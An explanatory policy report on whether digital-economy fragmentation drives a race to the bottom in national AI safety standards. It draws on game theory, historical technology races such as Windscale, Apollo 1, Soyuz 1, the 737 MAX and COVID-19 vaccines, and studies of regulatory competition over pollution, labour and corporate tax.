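# Fragmentation of the digital economy and a race to the bottom in AI safety standards between nations

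## What fragmentation and a race to the bottom mean

Fragmentation of the digital economy is the division of a market that used to cross borders into separate markets, each limited to one country or a bloc of allied countries. Governments cause it through law or policy, sometimes just by writing incompatible rules. In a race to the bottom in artificial intelligence (AI) safety standards, countries or firms weaken their protections because their rivals do or may, and all of them end up with weaker protections than they would have chosen together. Both are concerns for AI because governments treat it as a source of wealth and military power, and because a single AI model, the trained program behind a product such as ChatGPT, can serve users in many countries at once.

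Fragmentation and a race to the bottom can each happen without the other. Two blocs could stop selling each other chips while both kept strict safety rules. Two countries with open trade between them could still weaken their safety rules to compete with each other.

### Fragmentation and how to recognise it

The wider term, "geoeconomic fragmentation", comes from economists at the International Monetary Fund. Aiyar, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Geoeconomic Fragmentation and the Future of Multilateralism*, used it to mean a policy-driven reversal of economic integration. The motive may be national security, less reliance on other countries or jobs at home. *Geo-economic fragmentation and the world economy*, a VoxEU column on the same work, excludes declines in trade caused by changing tastes or technology, such as a shift from manufactured goods towards services. It also excludes limits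 on foreign exposure that a government sets to keep its own financial system stable.

The digital economy has layers, and governments can put up barriers in any of them. The base layer is chips, the processors that train and run AI models. An export control, a government ban or licence requirement on selling a technology abroad, can stop a chipmaker from supplying an existing customer. Computing centres, which house thousands of these chips, are another layer, and a government can forbid foreign firms to own centres on its soil. Data, also a layer, are the text, images and records that models learn from. The typical barrier here is data localisation, a legal duty to store or process data inside a country.

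Model suppliers may themselves withdraw from a country. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee a public tracker of digital regulation, cite OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which left China in 2024. Applications, the products that people build on models, can also be withdrawn. Apple removed generative AI apps, which produce text or images on request, from its Chinese app store in response to new Chinese rules.

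Rules form a separate layer because a firm must satisfy them before it can sell. Fritz and Giardini compared eleven AI rulebooks paragraph by paragraph and found that governments with the same stated principles make different demands. For example, China and the European Union (EU) both regulate discrimination by AI, but China requires providers of generative AI to prevent ethnically discriminatory content, while the EU requires precautions against bias in the training data of systems it classes as high-risk. A firm selling in both places must meet both requirements, and the expense may lead a small company to give up a market, though a large one can absorb it.

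The digital economy has fragmented if a firm or user can no longer buy or supply across a border what it could before, or can do so only at a higher cost. By this definition, a minister's speech about technological sovereignty is not fragmentation, and neither is a worldwide chip shortage, which raises prices on both sides of every border. VoxEU's column uses counts of new trade restrictions. These measure how often governments act, but a restriction may change very little if nobody enforces it or traders can easily get round it. New products are harder to classify. Fritz and Giardini mention that Meta, the owner of Facebook, delayed its AI tools in the EU over regulatory concerns. Europeans lost nothing they already had, but it is reasonable to count the delay as mild fragmentation because a firm that used to launch its products everywhere at once held some back from the EU.

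### What counts as an AI safety standard

AI safety standards are requirements meant to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or loss of human control. Some are laws, such as a duty to test a model before release or to report accidents. Others are technical standards, in which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization set out how to test a system or manage its risks. Companies can usually ignore technical standards until a law or a customer requires them. The rest are commitments that companies make themselves, mainly in safety frameworks. These published policies state which dangers a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a set level of danger. They mostly cover frontier models, those among the most capable at the time.

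These standards change at different speeds. United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* (2026) observes that a safety protocol at one major laboratory can influence development faster than a treaty that takes years to negotiate. They also weaken in different ways. A parliament can repeal or postpone a law, or leave it in force without funding inspectors. A standards committee can write loose requirements, and a company can rewrite its own policy whenever its board agrees. Standards are therefore better judged by what developers must do, and actually do, before and after they release a model than by the wording of a statute alone.

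### The race as a game between two countries

American lawyers worried about this kind of competition long before computers. Swire (1996), in *The Race to Laxity and the Race to Undesirability*, quotes Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1933 of states competing to register companies: "The Race was one not of diligence but of laxity." Radaelli (2004), in *The Puzzle of Regulatory Competition*, gives the usual account, in which one country lowers its standards to attract capital and skilled workers, and others lose business and lower theirs in response, until all are worse off than if they had coordinated.

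A simple game shows why sensible governments might choose lax AI rules. Countries A and B each choose strict or lax rules without knowing the other's choice. Each country's payoff represents how well it does overall, counting wealth, power and accidents.

| A's rules | B's rules | Payoffs to A and B if laxity alone earns 4 | Payoffs to A and B if laxity alone earns 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
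| Lax | Strict | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Strict | Lax | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Lax | Lax | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that if B is strict, A gets 3 points from strict rules and 4 from lax ones. If B is lax, A gets 0 from strict rules and 1 from lax ones. A gets one point more from lax rules whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore choose lax rules and get 1 point each, although they would each have got 3 if both had been strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

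If the payoff for being lax against a strict rival falls from 4 to 2, a country that expects its rival to be strict does better by being strict too, scoring 3 instead of 2. If it expects its rival to be lax, it still does better by being lax, scoring 1 instead of 0. If *p* is the probability A assigns to B being strict, strict rules bring A an average of 3*p* and lax rules 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A does better with strict rules when *p* is above one half. The best choice now depends on how much each country trusts the other to be strict. This game is called a trust dilemma, an assurance game or a stag hunt, the last after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026) think that global AI competition resembles a stag hunt more than a race.

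Whether 4 or 2 is closer to the truth depends on how much a country would gain by being the only one with lax safety standards. People who favour racing expect it to gain a great deal, because the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, might be able to dominate the rest. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start from payoffs much like the first game's but lower the reward for racing alone, because rivals could steal the leader's model, copy it or sabotage the project. Abiri (2025) also doubts that a lead would last, and notes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) instead stress that the winner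 might lose control of what it had built.

A gap that closed quickly in one period could widen in another, especially if AI systems begin to speed up AI research, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that their considerations are not conclusive. Mathematical models of AI races define the conditions more exactly. In the model from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), either game can arise, depending on whether the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds the risk that both countries share.

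The answer matters for policy because the two games call for different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, talking does not help much. Holzinger (2003), in *Common Goods, Matrix Games and Institutional Response*, explains that even after both sides agree that joint strictness is best, each still gains by breaking the agreement, so they need a binding contract and someone to enforce it. In an assurance game, consultation should be enough, since neither side wants to cheat on a partner who keeps its word. The effect of inspection also depends on the game. Proof that B is strict reassures A in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it shows A that it can get the payoff of 4 by being lax, unless sanctions or some other penalty reduce that payoff.

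Trust is hard to establish, though. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) cites political scientist Robert Jervis's argument that states may fail to cooperate even when all of them want peace, because no authority above them makes their promises credible. Mistaking one game for the other is harmful either way. A government that wrongly sees a prisoner's dilemma will adopt lax standards, which gives its rival a reason to do the same. If it wrongly sees a trust game, it may be the only one with strict standards and get 0.

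### Three tests for a race to the bottom

To establish a race to the bottom, evidence has to show three things:

- standards fell;
- they fell because of what rivals did, or what governments or firms expected rivals to do;
- the parties would have preferred joint strictness.

It is harder to show that competition between countries caused standards to fall than to show that they fell. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance and finance, and set two conditions for a race: firms must move in response to differences in regulation, and governments must shape their rules to influence those moves. They found that both conditions are met only rarely. This is a good reason to distrust easy claims about a race in AI, but it does not refute them, because a government may relax its rules even if no firm moves, simply because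 it fears that a rival will get to a powerful technology first. Abiri calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", and adds that it persists because it serves companies that want less oversight and politicians who want a simple story. If so, some of the talk about rivals is a pretext. A rule weakened by lobbying is not evidence of a race if it would have been weakened without any rival.

Joint preference matters because lower standards are not always worse. Swire distinguishes a "race to laxity", in which rules loosen, from a "race to undesirability", in which the result is worse. Some scholars of company law accepted that competition between American states had loosened the rules but argued that shareholders gained from it. Preferences are hard to observe directly, so the best evidence is likely to be limits that governments proposed on condition that others adopt them, or statements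 by officials and executives that they would go slower if their competitors did.

Divergent rules alone do not meet these tests. The EU may require human oversight where China requires content moderation, without either having lowered its standards. Even when one country is clearly stricter, that may be because its citizens care more about the danger or can meet the standard more cheaply. In Holzinger's model, each country in this case keeps the standard it prefers.

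Repealing a bad rule also doesn't count as a race to the bottom, even if a country does it to keep up with a competitor. For example, a licence might require months of work from developers and catch no dangerous models. A country that scraps it lowers a standard on paper, but no country loses anything, because none would have wanted all of them to keep the licence.

### Possible links between the two risks

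Fragmentation might contribute to a race to the bottom. Where rules differ, a developer can practise regulatory arbitrage by moving its work, or threatening to move it, to the place with the rules it prefers. The United Nations University article warns that avoiding safety rules can then become a competitive advantage. In divided markets, each side may also know less about the other's laboratories, and in the trust game a country that cannot see how strict its rival is has less reason to be strict itself.

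Barriers might equally hold a race back. In Holzinger's model, two countries that must accept each other's products both choose low standards, because firms under the laxer rules can undersell the rest. If each country may instead refuse products that break its own standards, and manufacturers save money by making one version for both markets, both countries can settle on high standards. When the rules govern how firms make a product, barriers at the border let each country keep its preferred standard, and the market splits with no race in either direction. Holzinger was writing about environmental rules, but AI has counterparts to both kinds. A test that a model must pass before sale applies to the product, while a rule on how a laboratory guards a model during training applies to how the product is made.

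Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold (2024), in *AI Regulation*, describe a trade-off between the risks of arbitrage and fragmentation. They say this trade-off may lead countries with similar interests to harmonise their rules in clubs.

A race to the bottom could also contribute to fragmentation. A government that wants to win the race has reason to slow its rival, for example by withholding chips, as well as to speed up its own firms. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes American efforts to slow Chinese AI companies as spilling over into supply chains and other countries. Lax rules could also divide markets if buyers refuse AI systems from countries whose oversight they distrust. But if all countries dropped their rules, incompatible rules would no longer separate their markets. It is also possible that neither risk causes the other. Rivalry between states could lead to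 both export controls and weaker safety rules, and the two would then rise together, as they would if one caused the other.

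## Safety in earlier technology races, 1940s to 2020

Countries and companies have raced each other to build dangerous technologies since at least the 1940s, and some of those races ended in fatal accidents. To blame a race for an accident, we need to know which precautions people skipped, who decided to skip them and whether a rival was the reason. Official inquiries usually establish what went wrong, but often leave it unclear whether competition contributed much.

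### Nuclear weapons

The United States built the atomic bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was developing one. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, meeting with colleagues at Berkeley, California, calculated that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. His calculations were flawed, but the physicists kept worrying about a catastrophe until the first test in July 1945, according to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper on races for risky technologies (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022). The race with Germany had ended before the test. Allied investigators found in late 1944 that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, and Germany surrendered in May 1945. Fear of a rival therefore explains the start of the project better than the decision to go ahead with the test.

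Britain's worst nuclear accident also came out of a weapons programme. On 10 October 1957, the core of a reactor at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, caught fire and burned for three days. The reactor made plutonium for atomic bombs. Sun recounts that after the United States tested a very large hydrogen bomb in March 1954, the British government pressed its scientists for one too, and Windscale began making tritium, which its designers had never planned for. The designers had also not understood that neutrons knock atoms in the reactor's graphite out of place, which stores energy that can later escape as heat. Operators periodically released this energy by warming the core, and they were doing so when the fire started. Nobody died at the site, but estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 30 to 100.

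Investigators and historians have disagreed about who was to blame for the 1957 Windscale accident. The official inquiry's *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*, which drew on interviews with 37 people, found that staff had reheated the core too soon and too quickly, with instruments poorly suited to the job. The inquiry's chairman, Sir William Penney, also ran the bomb programme that needed the tritium. The government's published account criticised some of the staff, but Lorna Arnold, the nuclear industry's official historian, contradicts that account, according to Times Higher Education's *No stranger to fall-out*. *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold*, a review of her book by RogerBW (2015), gives the main causes as the demand for tritium as fast as possible and the designers' ignorance about the graphite.

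If Arnold is right, haste was a cause, but it is less clear whom Britain was racing. The London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* describes the overriding political aim of the hydrogen bomb programme as a special nuclear relationship with the United States, an ally. Britain was hurrying at least as much to be taken seriously by the United States as to keep up with the Soviet Union. It still took some precautions. Sir John Cockcroft, a senior physicist, had insisted on filters at the top of the reactor chimneys. Colleagues mocked them as an expensive delay, but according to Countryfile's *Britain's Chernobyl*, they caught roughly 90 percent of the escaping radioactive material.

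In the same month as the Windscale fire, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and many Americans concluded that the Soviets were also ahead in long-range missiles. In late 1957, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about missile production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap". Satellite photographs then showed no such gap. By September 1961, American analysts had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was about four.

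Overestimating the Soviet missile force led the United States to take greater risks with its own nuclear weapons. In 1958 the US Air Force began trial flights to keep some armed bombers in the air, where a surprise missile attack could not destroy them. One of these bombers broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, killing three of its crew and dropping two hydrogen bombs. Parker Jones, a weapons safety engineer, later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding. Some of this risk might have been worth taking anyway, because bombers on the ground were vulnerable, but planners judged the urgency by missiles that the Soviet Union did not have. Even after getting better information, the United States continued its build-up and had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. In models of AI races, too, knowing more about a rival does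 not always make the race safer.

Nuclear rivals sometimes helped each other to be safe. Stafford and colleagues describe how President Dwight Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons on their own authority if Soviet forces invaded, even though he knew that "something foolish down the chain of command" could start a war. One remedy was the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from using a weapon without a secret code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962. That December John McNaughton, a senior Defense Department lawyer, described them in a public speech, and American officials were content for the Soviet Union to learn of them. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States stood to gain if the Soviet Union copied the locks.

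The standard held in this case because a president could impose it on his own armed forces, and because telling the Soviet Union about the locks did not help it defeat American weapons. Military AI poses a similar shared danger. Stafford and colleagues give the example of a system that analyses intelligence, wrongly concludes that an attack is coming and recommends striking first. But they also point out that somebody who steals the design of a physical weapon still needs materials and a factory, whereas somebody who steals the code of a cyberweapon has the weapon itself.

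### The race to the Moon

On 27 January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee during a launch pad rehearsal in Florida. NASA, the American space agency, had filled the sealed cabin with pure oxygen, in which many materials burn violently, at slightly more than normal air pressure. The hatch took at least 90 seconds to remove and opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut. According to the official inquiry, the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, the organisations in charge had not identified the test as hazardous, so no fire, rescue or medical teams were present. The main contractor, North American Aviation, had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering orders unfinished.

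*The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* recounts that Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American, warned in a 1964 journal article that the pure oxygen was a fire hazard. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the spacecraft, four months before the accident a General Electric executive warned Joseph Shea, who managed the project, about fires on the ground. Shea and his engineers had considered a mixture of gases in 1965 but decided that pure oxygen was safer, simpler and lighter. They had thought mainly about fires in space, where the cabin pressure would be much lower.

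The race with the Soviet Union is less clearly to blame for the Apollo 204 fire. In the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968), senators attributed the failure to overconfidence and complacency after years of safe flights and tests with pure oxygen. Frank Borman, an astronaut on the review board, called it an oversight and rejected the charge of overconfidence. The writer Eric Bergaust accused NASA of putting speed above safety while denying that it was in a race. *Chariots for Apollo* answers that schedules do not fully explain the fire, and quotes Grissom's view that the conquest of space was worth the risk of life. This answer is weak because an astronaut can accept the risks of spaceflight without accepting a hazard that nobody has told him about. The best documentary evidence of haste is also weak. NASA issued 209 pages of revised test procedures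 the evening before the fire, but the review board found that the revision did not contribute to it.

The aftermath of the Apollo 1 fire is better evidence about how racing affects safety than the fire itself. The senators who reviewed the accident wanted NASA to keep its goal of landing on the Moon by the end of 1969, but wrote that safety had to come first even if target dates slipped. Two of them, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that landing in the next decade would "in no way be a political or technical disaster". NASA redesigned the hatch, restricted flammable materials and set up a flight safety office, while Congress ordered a separate panel of safety advisers. The programme's estimated cost rose by $472 million to $23.19 billion, mostly because of the longer schedule. Astronauts did not fly again until October 1968, and NASA still reached the Moon in July 1969. However, pausing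 is easier when a rival is also in trouble, and the Soviet programme had by then suffered its own disaster.

The case that rivalry cost a life is much stronger for the Soyuz 1 disaster. *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's history of the Soviet space programme for NASA, describes three attempts to fly the new Soyuz spacecraft without a crew. The first, in November 1966, went out of control in orbit and destroyed itself on the way down. In December the escape rocket fired by mistake on the launch pad, causing an explosion that killed one man. The third reached orbit in February 1967, but a hole opened in its heat shield during the return, and a crew would have died. Parachutes had also failed in two of seven drop tests.

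Siddiqi thinks an outsider would have expected another uncrewed flight, but Vasily Mishin, the chief designer, and most of his engineers recommended sending a cosmonaut. One department head, Ivan Prudnikov, objected that they had not tested the new heat shield enough. Soyuz 1 took off on 23 April 1967 with Vladimir Komarov aboard and soon lost the use of a solar panel. Komarov died the next day when the parachute failed on landing. The Soviet press blamed twisted parachute lines and, according to Smithsonian Magazine, the exact circumstances stayed largely secret for decades. The Space Review reports that investigators thought the main parachute had probably failed to come out of its container.

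The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for almost two years, during which the Americans had flown ten Gemini missions. Siddiqi concludes that this lag motivated the decision, and he finds clear pressure from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and from Dmitry Ustinov, who oversaw the programme. A deputy minister was signing lists of bonuses for faster work. In 1990 Mishin complained that his superiors had always hurried his team, but he insisted that deadlines had not caused any errors, because no supervisor would have approved a system he was unsure of. A few days before the launch, General Nikolai Kamanin, who oversaw the cosmonauts, wrote in his diary that he was not fully confident of success but had no strong grounds to object. His diary suggests how pressure can influence a decision even when no one orders engineers to ignore a known fault. After three failed tests, the people in charge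 still required a strong reason to stop the launch, rather than strong evidence that it should go ahead.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX came out of a rivalry between companies. In December 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus announced the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its main short-haul airliner, and Boeing responded in 2011 with a new version of the 737. Its larger engines affected the aircraft's stability in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. On 29 October 2018 MCAS acted on false data from a single sensor, and a Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in the same way, killing all 157 people aboard.

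*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, lists several precautions that Boeing skipped. The company let MCAS depend on one sensor, did not classify it as safety-critical and did not tell pilots that it existed. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing did not share this finding with the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the rules did not require it to.

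The FAA had also delegated much of its work to Boeing, where employees called authorized representatives could check designs against the rules on the FAA's behalf. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an older system, which would avoid closer scrutiny and extra pilot training. In 2016 a representative raised questions within Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the problems that later caused the crashes, but did not take them to the FAA. Competition with Airbus gave Boeing a motive to cut corners, and delegation made it easier to do so. That competition can't explain the delegation itself, since Boeing received its delegated powers in 2009, before the A320neo existed.

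Some people dispute that competition mattered so much. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* objects that the finding about pressure from the A320neo rests partly on a newspaper article. The criticism of that footnote is fair, but the investigators also collected about 600,000 pages of records and interviewed senior managers. Rick Larsen, the Democrat who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said that managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*. This is good evidence of schedule pressure, but it does not show how much of the pressure came from Airbus and how much from an ordinary wish to save money.

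Foreign regulators did more than the FAA to uphold the safety standard. China, the EU and Canada were among those that grounded the 737 MAX before the FAA did so, three days after the second crash. National control over markets helped safety here, because each country could refuse a product that another had approved. AI companies resemble Boeing in that they test their own models under safety frameworks they write themselves. But authorities could find and ground every 737 MAX within days, whereas software is much harder to recall once it has escaped. Stafford and colleagues give the example of cyberweapons that criminals stole from the US government and then used.

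### COVID-19 vaccines

In 2020 governments competed to be first with a vaccine against COVID-19, for prestige as well as health. Russia named its vaccine Sputnik V, after the satellite, and approved it on 11 August, after trials in 76 people but before the large final-stage trial. In a final-stage trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and count how many in each group fall ill. Such a trial can also reveal side effects too rare to appear in a small one.

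Western regulators still required large final trials for Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for at least 50 percent effectiveness and then, in October 2020, for a median of two months of follow-up after the last dose. The White House resisted the follow-up rule, which in practice ruled out authorisation before the presidential election in November, but the FDA published it anyway. Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December and the United States on 11 December. Most of the speed came from overlapping earlier stages of testing and from government funding that let factories start production before the results came in, so it did not require smaller final trials.

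Sputnik V was 91.6 percent effective in interim results from about 20,000 people, which *The Lancet* published in February 2021. But nobody could have known that when Russia approved the vaccine in August 2020, and approving a bad vaccine the same way would have harmed many people. The EU's medicines regulator never authorised Sputnik V.

The FDA could hold its position because it had the legal power to keep a vaccine off the market and, since 1962, to demand proof of effectiveness, so it did not need to invent a standard during the race. The companies also had reasons to wait. In September 2020, when many people doubted they would take a vaccine, the heads of nine drugmakers pledged not to seek approval until final-stage trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. AI developers face similar pressure to be first, but AI is harder to test. A vaccine trial is designed to answer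 a narrow question about one product, while Stafford and colleagues note that the growing complexity of AI systems makes their behaviour in new situations especially hard to predict.

### How far the cases can be generalised

Windscale, Apollo 1, Soyuz 1 and the 737 MAX are famous because they went wrong. They can help explain how a race might cause an accident, but not how often races do. Four disasters would mean that half of all races ended badly if there had been eight comparable races, but only one in twenty if there had been eighty. There is no agreed list of technology races from which to calculate the true rate. The locks and the vaccines don't solve this problem, because they were also hand-picked, as examples of standards that held.

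A fair test would also compare races with similar projects that had no rival. NASA lost seven astronauts in the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and seven more in Columbia in 2003, long after it had won the race to the Moon. Investigators of both accidents criticised schedule pressure, so managers can evidently create dangerous deadlines without a competitor. Secrecy, on the other hand, can make races look safer than they were. Stafford and colleagues note that pathogens escaped from Soviet biological weapons laboratories several times, and accidents like these may never become public. Research on environmental, labour, tax and banking rules has an advantage because it can compare many countries over many years, including those where nothing went wrong.

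Even a perfect count of past accidents might be a poor guide to AI, because the victims could be different. The Apollo fire killed American astronauts and the Soyuz 1 crash killed a Soviet cosmonaut, so each country suffered most of the harm from its own haste, and its government had a strong reason to be more careful next time. Stafford and colleagues consider technologies whose failures would also harm rivals and neutral countries. A government racing to build one of these has less reason to be careful, because much of the damage would fall on other countries.

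## National standards in competition over trade, tax and finance, 1970s to 2026

Since the 1970s, governments have lifted many restrictions on trade and on moving capital abroad, and critics have warned that mobile firms would force national standards down. Researchers have tested this by measuring either whether firms leave countries with strict rules or whether governments weaken their rules after rival governments do. They found weak evidence of a race to the bottom in pollution rules, somewhat stronger evidence in the enforcement of labour rights, and the strongest evidence in company taxes.

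### Pollution havens

Many rich countries passed their first strong laws against air and water pollution around 1970, and economists began to ask whether dirty industries would move to countries with weak environmental rules, known as "pollution havens". Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 130 manufacturing industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports grew most in the industries whose pollution-control costs had risen most. But regulation accounted for only about a tenth of the total growth in trade for the average industry.

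*The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed studies that measured the effects of environmental rules after they came into force, mostly by comparing countries. It concluded that strict rules can reduce trade, employment and productivity in the short run and affect where firms build plants, especially in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. However, these effects are small compared with general trends in production. Strict rules also encourage firms to invent cleaner technology, but the benefits to firms do not seem large enough to offset the cost of the rules.

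The EU's emissions trading system, which requires power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, is a more recent test. A summary by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, reports that the system cut emissions by 10 percent between 2005 and 2012. The OECD's *The European Union Emissions Trading System and its economic and environmental impacts* reports that the effects on firms' economic performance were insignificant or positive. But firms got most of their permits free in those years, so a more expensive scheme might have hurt them.

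All these studies are limited to rules that governments adopted, and a government that fears losing factories may never adopt a strict one. The findings are therefore good evidence that moderately strict pollution rules do not drive much industry abroad, but weaker evidence that competition has had no influence on how strict the rules are.

### Labour rights in law and in practice

In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) used a statistical model to relate each country's labour rights score to the scores of other countries, with data on 135 countries over 17 years. They found that a country tends to cut its labour standards when other countries cut theirs. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the text of labour laws. An earlier draft, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, covered 148 developing countries over 18 years and found the strongest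 competition among countries whose standards were already low.

The difference between law and enforcement makes sense, because unions and trading partners will notice if a government repeals a labour code, but it can send out fewer inspectors without drawing much attention. A study of statutes alone would miss much of this decline.

The scores, however, mostly cover collective rights, such as forming a union and bargaining over pay. Janz and Messerschmidt point out that researchers cannot use such data to distinguish between types of labour rights, and cite a warning against treating collective rights as a measure of overall working conditions. Factories might become safer while unions become weaker. Governments might also move together because of a shared recession or political trend, which could look like competition in the model.

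Theory also does not settle whether competition for investment lowers labour standards. In Im and McLaren's (2021) model, stronger labour rights can only discourage foreign companies from investing, but they also help workers take a larger share of those companies' profits. Im and McLaren therefore find no reason to expect a race to the bottom rather than to the top. A later version, *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, predicts that every country chooses stricter standards than it would without trade, because trade makes countries richer and richer countries want better standards. It also predicts that new competitors entering the world economy can still push standards down in some countries. In preliminary tests, Im and McLaren found no strong evidence of an effect in either direction.

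### Corporate tax rates

The case for a race to the bottom is strongest in corporate tax. The average rate among OECD countries fell from nearly 50 percent in the early 1980s to under 35 percent by 2001. In *Do countries compete over corporate tax rates?*, Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano (2008) examined 21 of these countries between 1982 and 1999. They estimated that when other countries cut their rates by 10 percentage points, a country cut its own by about 7 on average. In a 2002 draft, Devereux and colleagues also found that countries with above-average rates reacted more strongly than the rest.

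Corporate tax rates may have fallen together because finance ministers all came to believe that lower rates were good for growth, so the shared decline does not prove competition. Devereux and Loretz (2012), in *What do we know about corporate tax competition?*, explain that when a model compares each country with the simple average of the others, it is hard to separate a reaction to rivals from a trend that affects everyone. They cite a study by Michael Overesch and Johannes Rincke that gave more weight to nearby countries, controlled for shocks common to all, and found a long-run reaction of similar size.

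Capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money across borders, provide better evidence. Devereux and colleagues found that countries responded to one another's tax rates only if they had no such controls. Competition for investment would produce this pattern, but a shared change of opinion should have affected closed economies too. The researchers attribute almost all of the fall in tax rates that their model predicts to the relaxation of capital controls.

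Later reviews support the general finding, but the estimates depend heavily on method. Heimberger's *Corporate tax competition* combined 604 estimates from 33 studies. The results pointed to competition, and there was no consistent sign that journals had favoured studies that found it. However, technical choices such as how to weight other countries changed the estimates. *Do jurisdictions compete on taxes?* (Costa-Font, De-Albuquerque and Doucouliagos, 2014) found interaction between governments in every country studied, but no growth in tax competition over time.

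Governments competing for investment also kept substantial taxes on it, partly because companies value being near customers, suppliers and skilled workers. In the simplest models, by contrast, capital moves freely between many small countries until the tax on new investment falls to zero. Devereux adds in *Tax Competition* that revenue from company taxes has generally not fallen as a share of national income, possibly because profits have grown. That makes the harm harder to measure, though governments might have collected even more if they had not cut their rates.

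Competition has also moved to less visible parts of the tax system. A government can leave its headline rate alone and allow larger deductions, which reduce the tax base, the profit to which the rate applies. *The Hidden Role of Tax Base Reforms* (2025) estimates that changes in headline rates lowered the average effective rate in the EU by 0.9 percentage points, and changes to the base by another 0.6. As with labour inspections, the published standard shows only part of the decline.

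### The 15 percent minimum tax

In October 2021 more than 130 countries and jurisdictions agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for companies with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The agreement bears on the third test for a race to the bottom, whether the competitors would have preferred that all of them be stricter. *Pareto-Improving Minimum Corporate Taxation* (2021), an International Monetary Fund paper, calculates that a minimum can plausibly benefit low-tax countries as well as high-tax ones, which could explain why tax havens, places that attract companies with very low taxes, consented. When high-tax countries no longer fear losing so much business, they can raise their own rates, which lets low-tax countries charge more and still be cheaper.

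The agreement can work without every country's cooperation. Suppose a company makes €100 million in a country and pays €5 million in tax there. It owes about €10 million more, less an allowance for its staff and buildings. That country can collect this top-up first. If it doesn't, the company's home country can, and if neither does, other countries where the company operates can. A tax haven that stays out therefore saves the company nothing and gives the revenue to another government.

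The United States supported the global minimum tax agreement under President Biden but never put it into law. President Trump rejected it in January 2025, and Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied it to American companies. In January 2026, 147 countries and jurisdictions accepted a compromise, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* describes as a "side by side" arrangement. According to Wolters Kluwer's *The Side-by-Side Package and the fate of the Global Minimum Tax*, it shields groups with American headquarters from both fallback rules, under which the home country or a third country collects the top-up tax. The accounting network RSM notes that only the United States qualified when the package came out.

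The exemption still lets a country charge the top-up on profits that an American company makes there, and many want to. Ireland expects €5 billion from the tax in 2027 and €3 billion a year in the longer term (The Irish Times, *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year*, 2026). Saudi Arabia will start charging it in January 2027 (Ata, *Saudi Arabia to introduce 15% minimum tax on multinational companies from 2027*, 2026). Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains, despite earlier fears that companies would leave.

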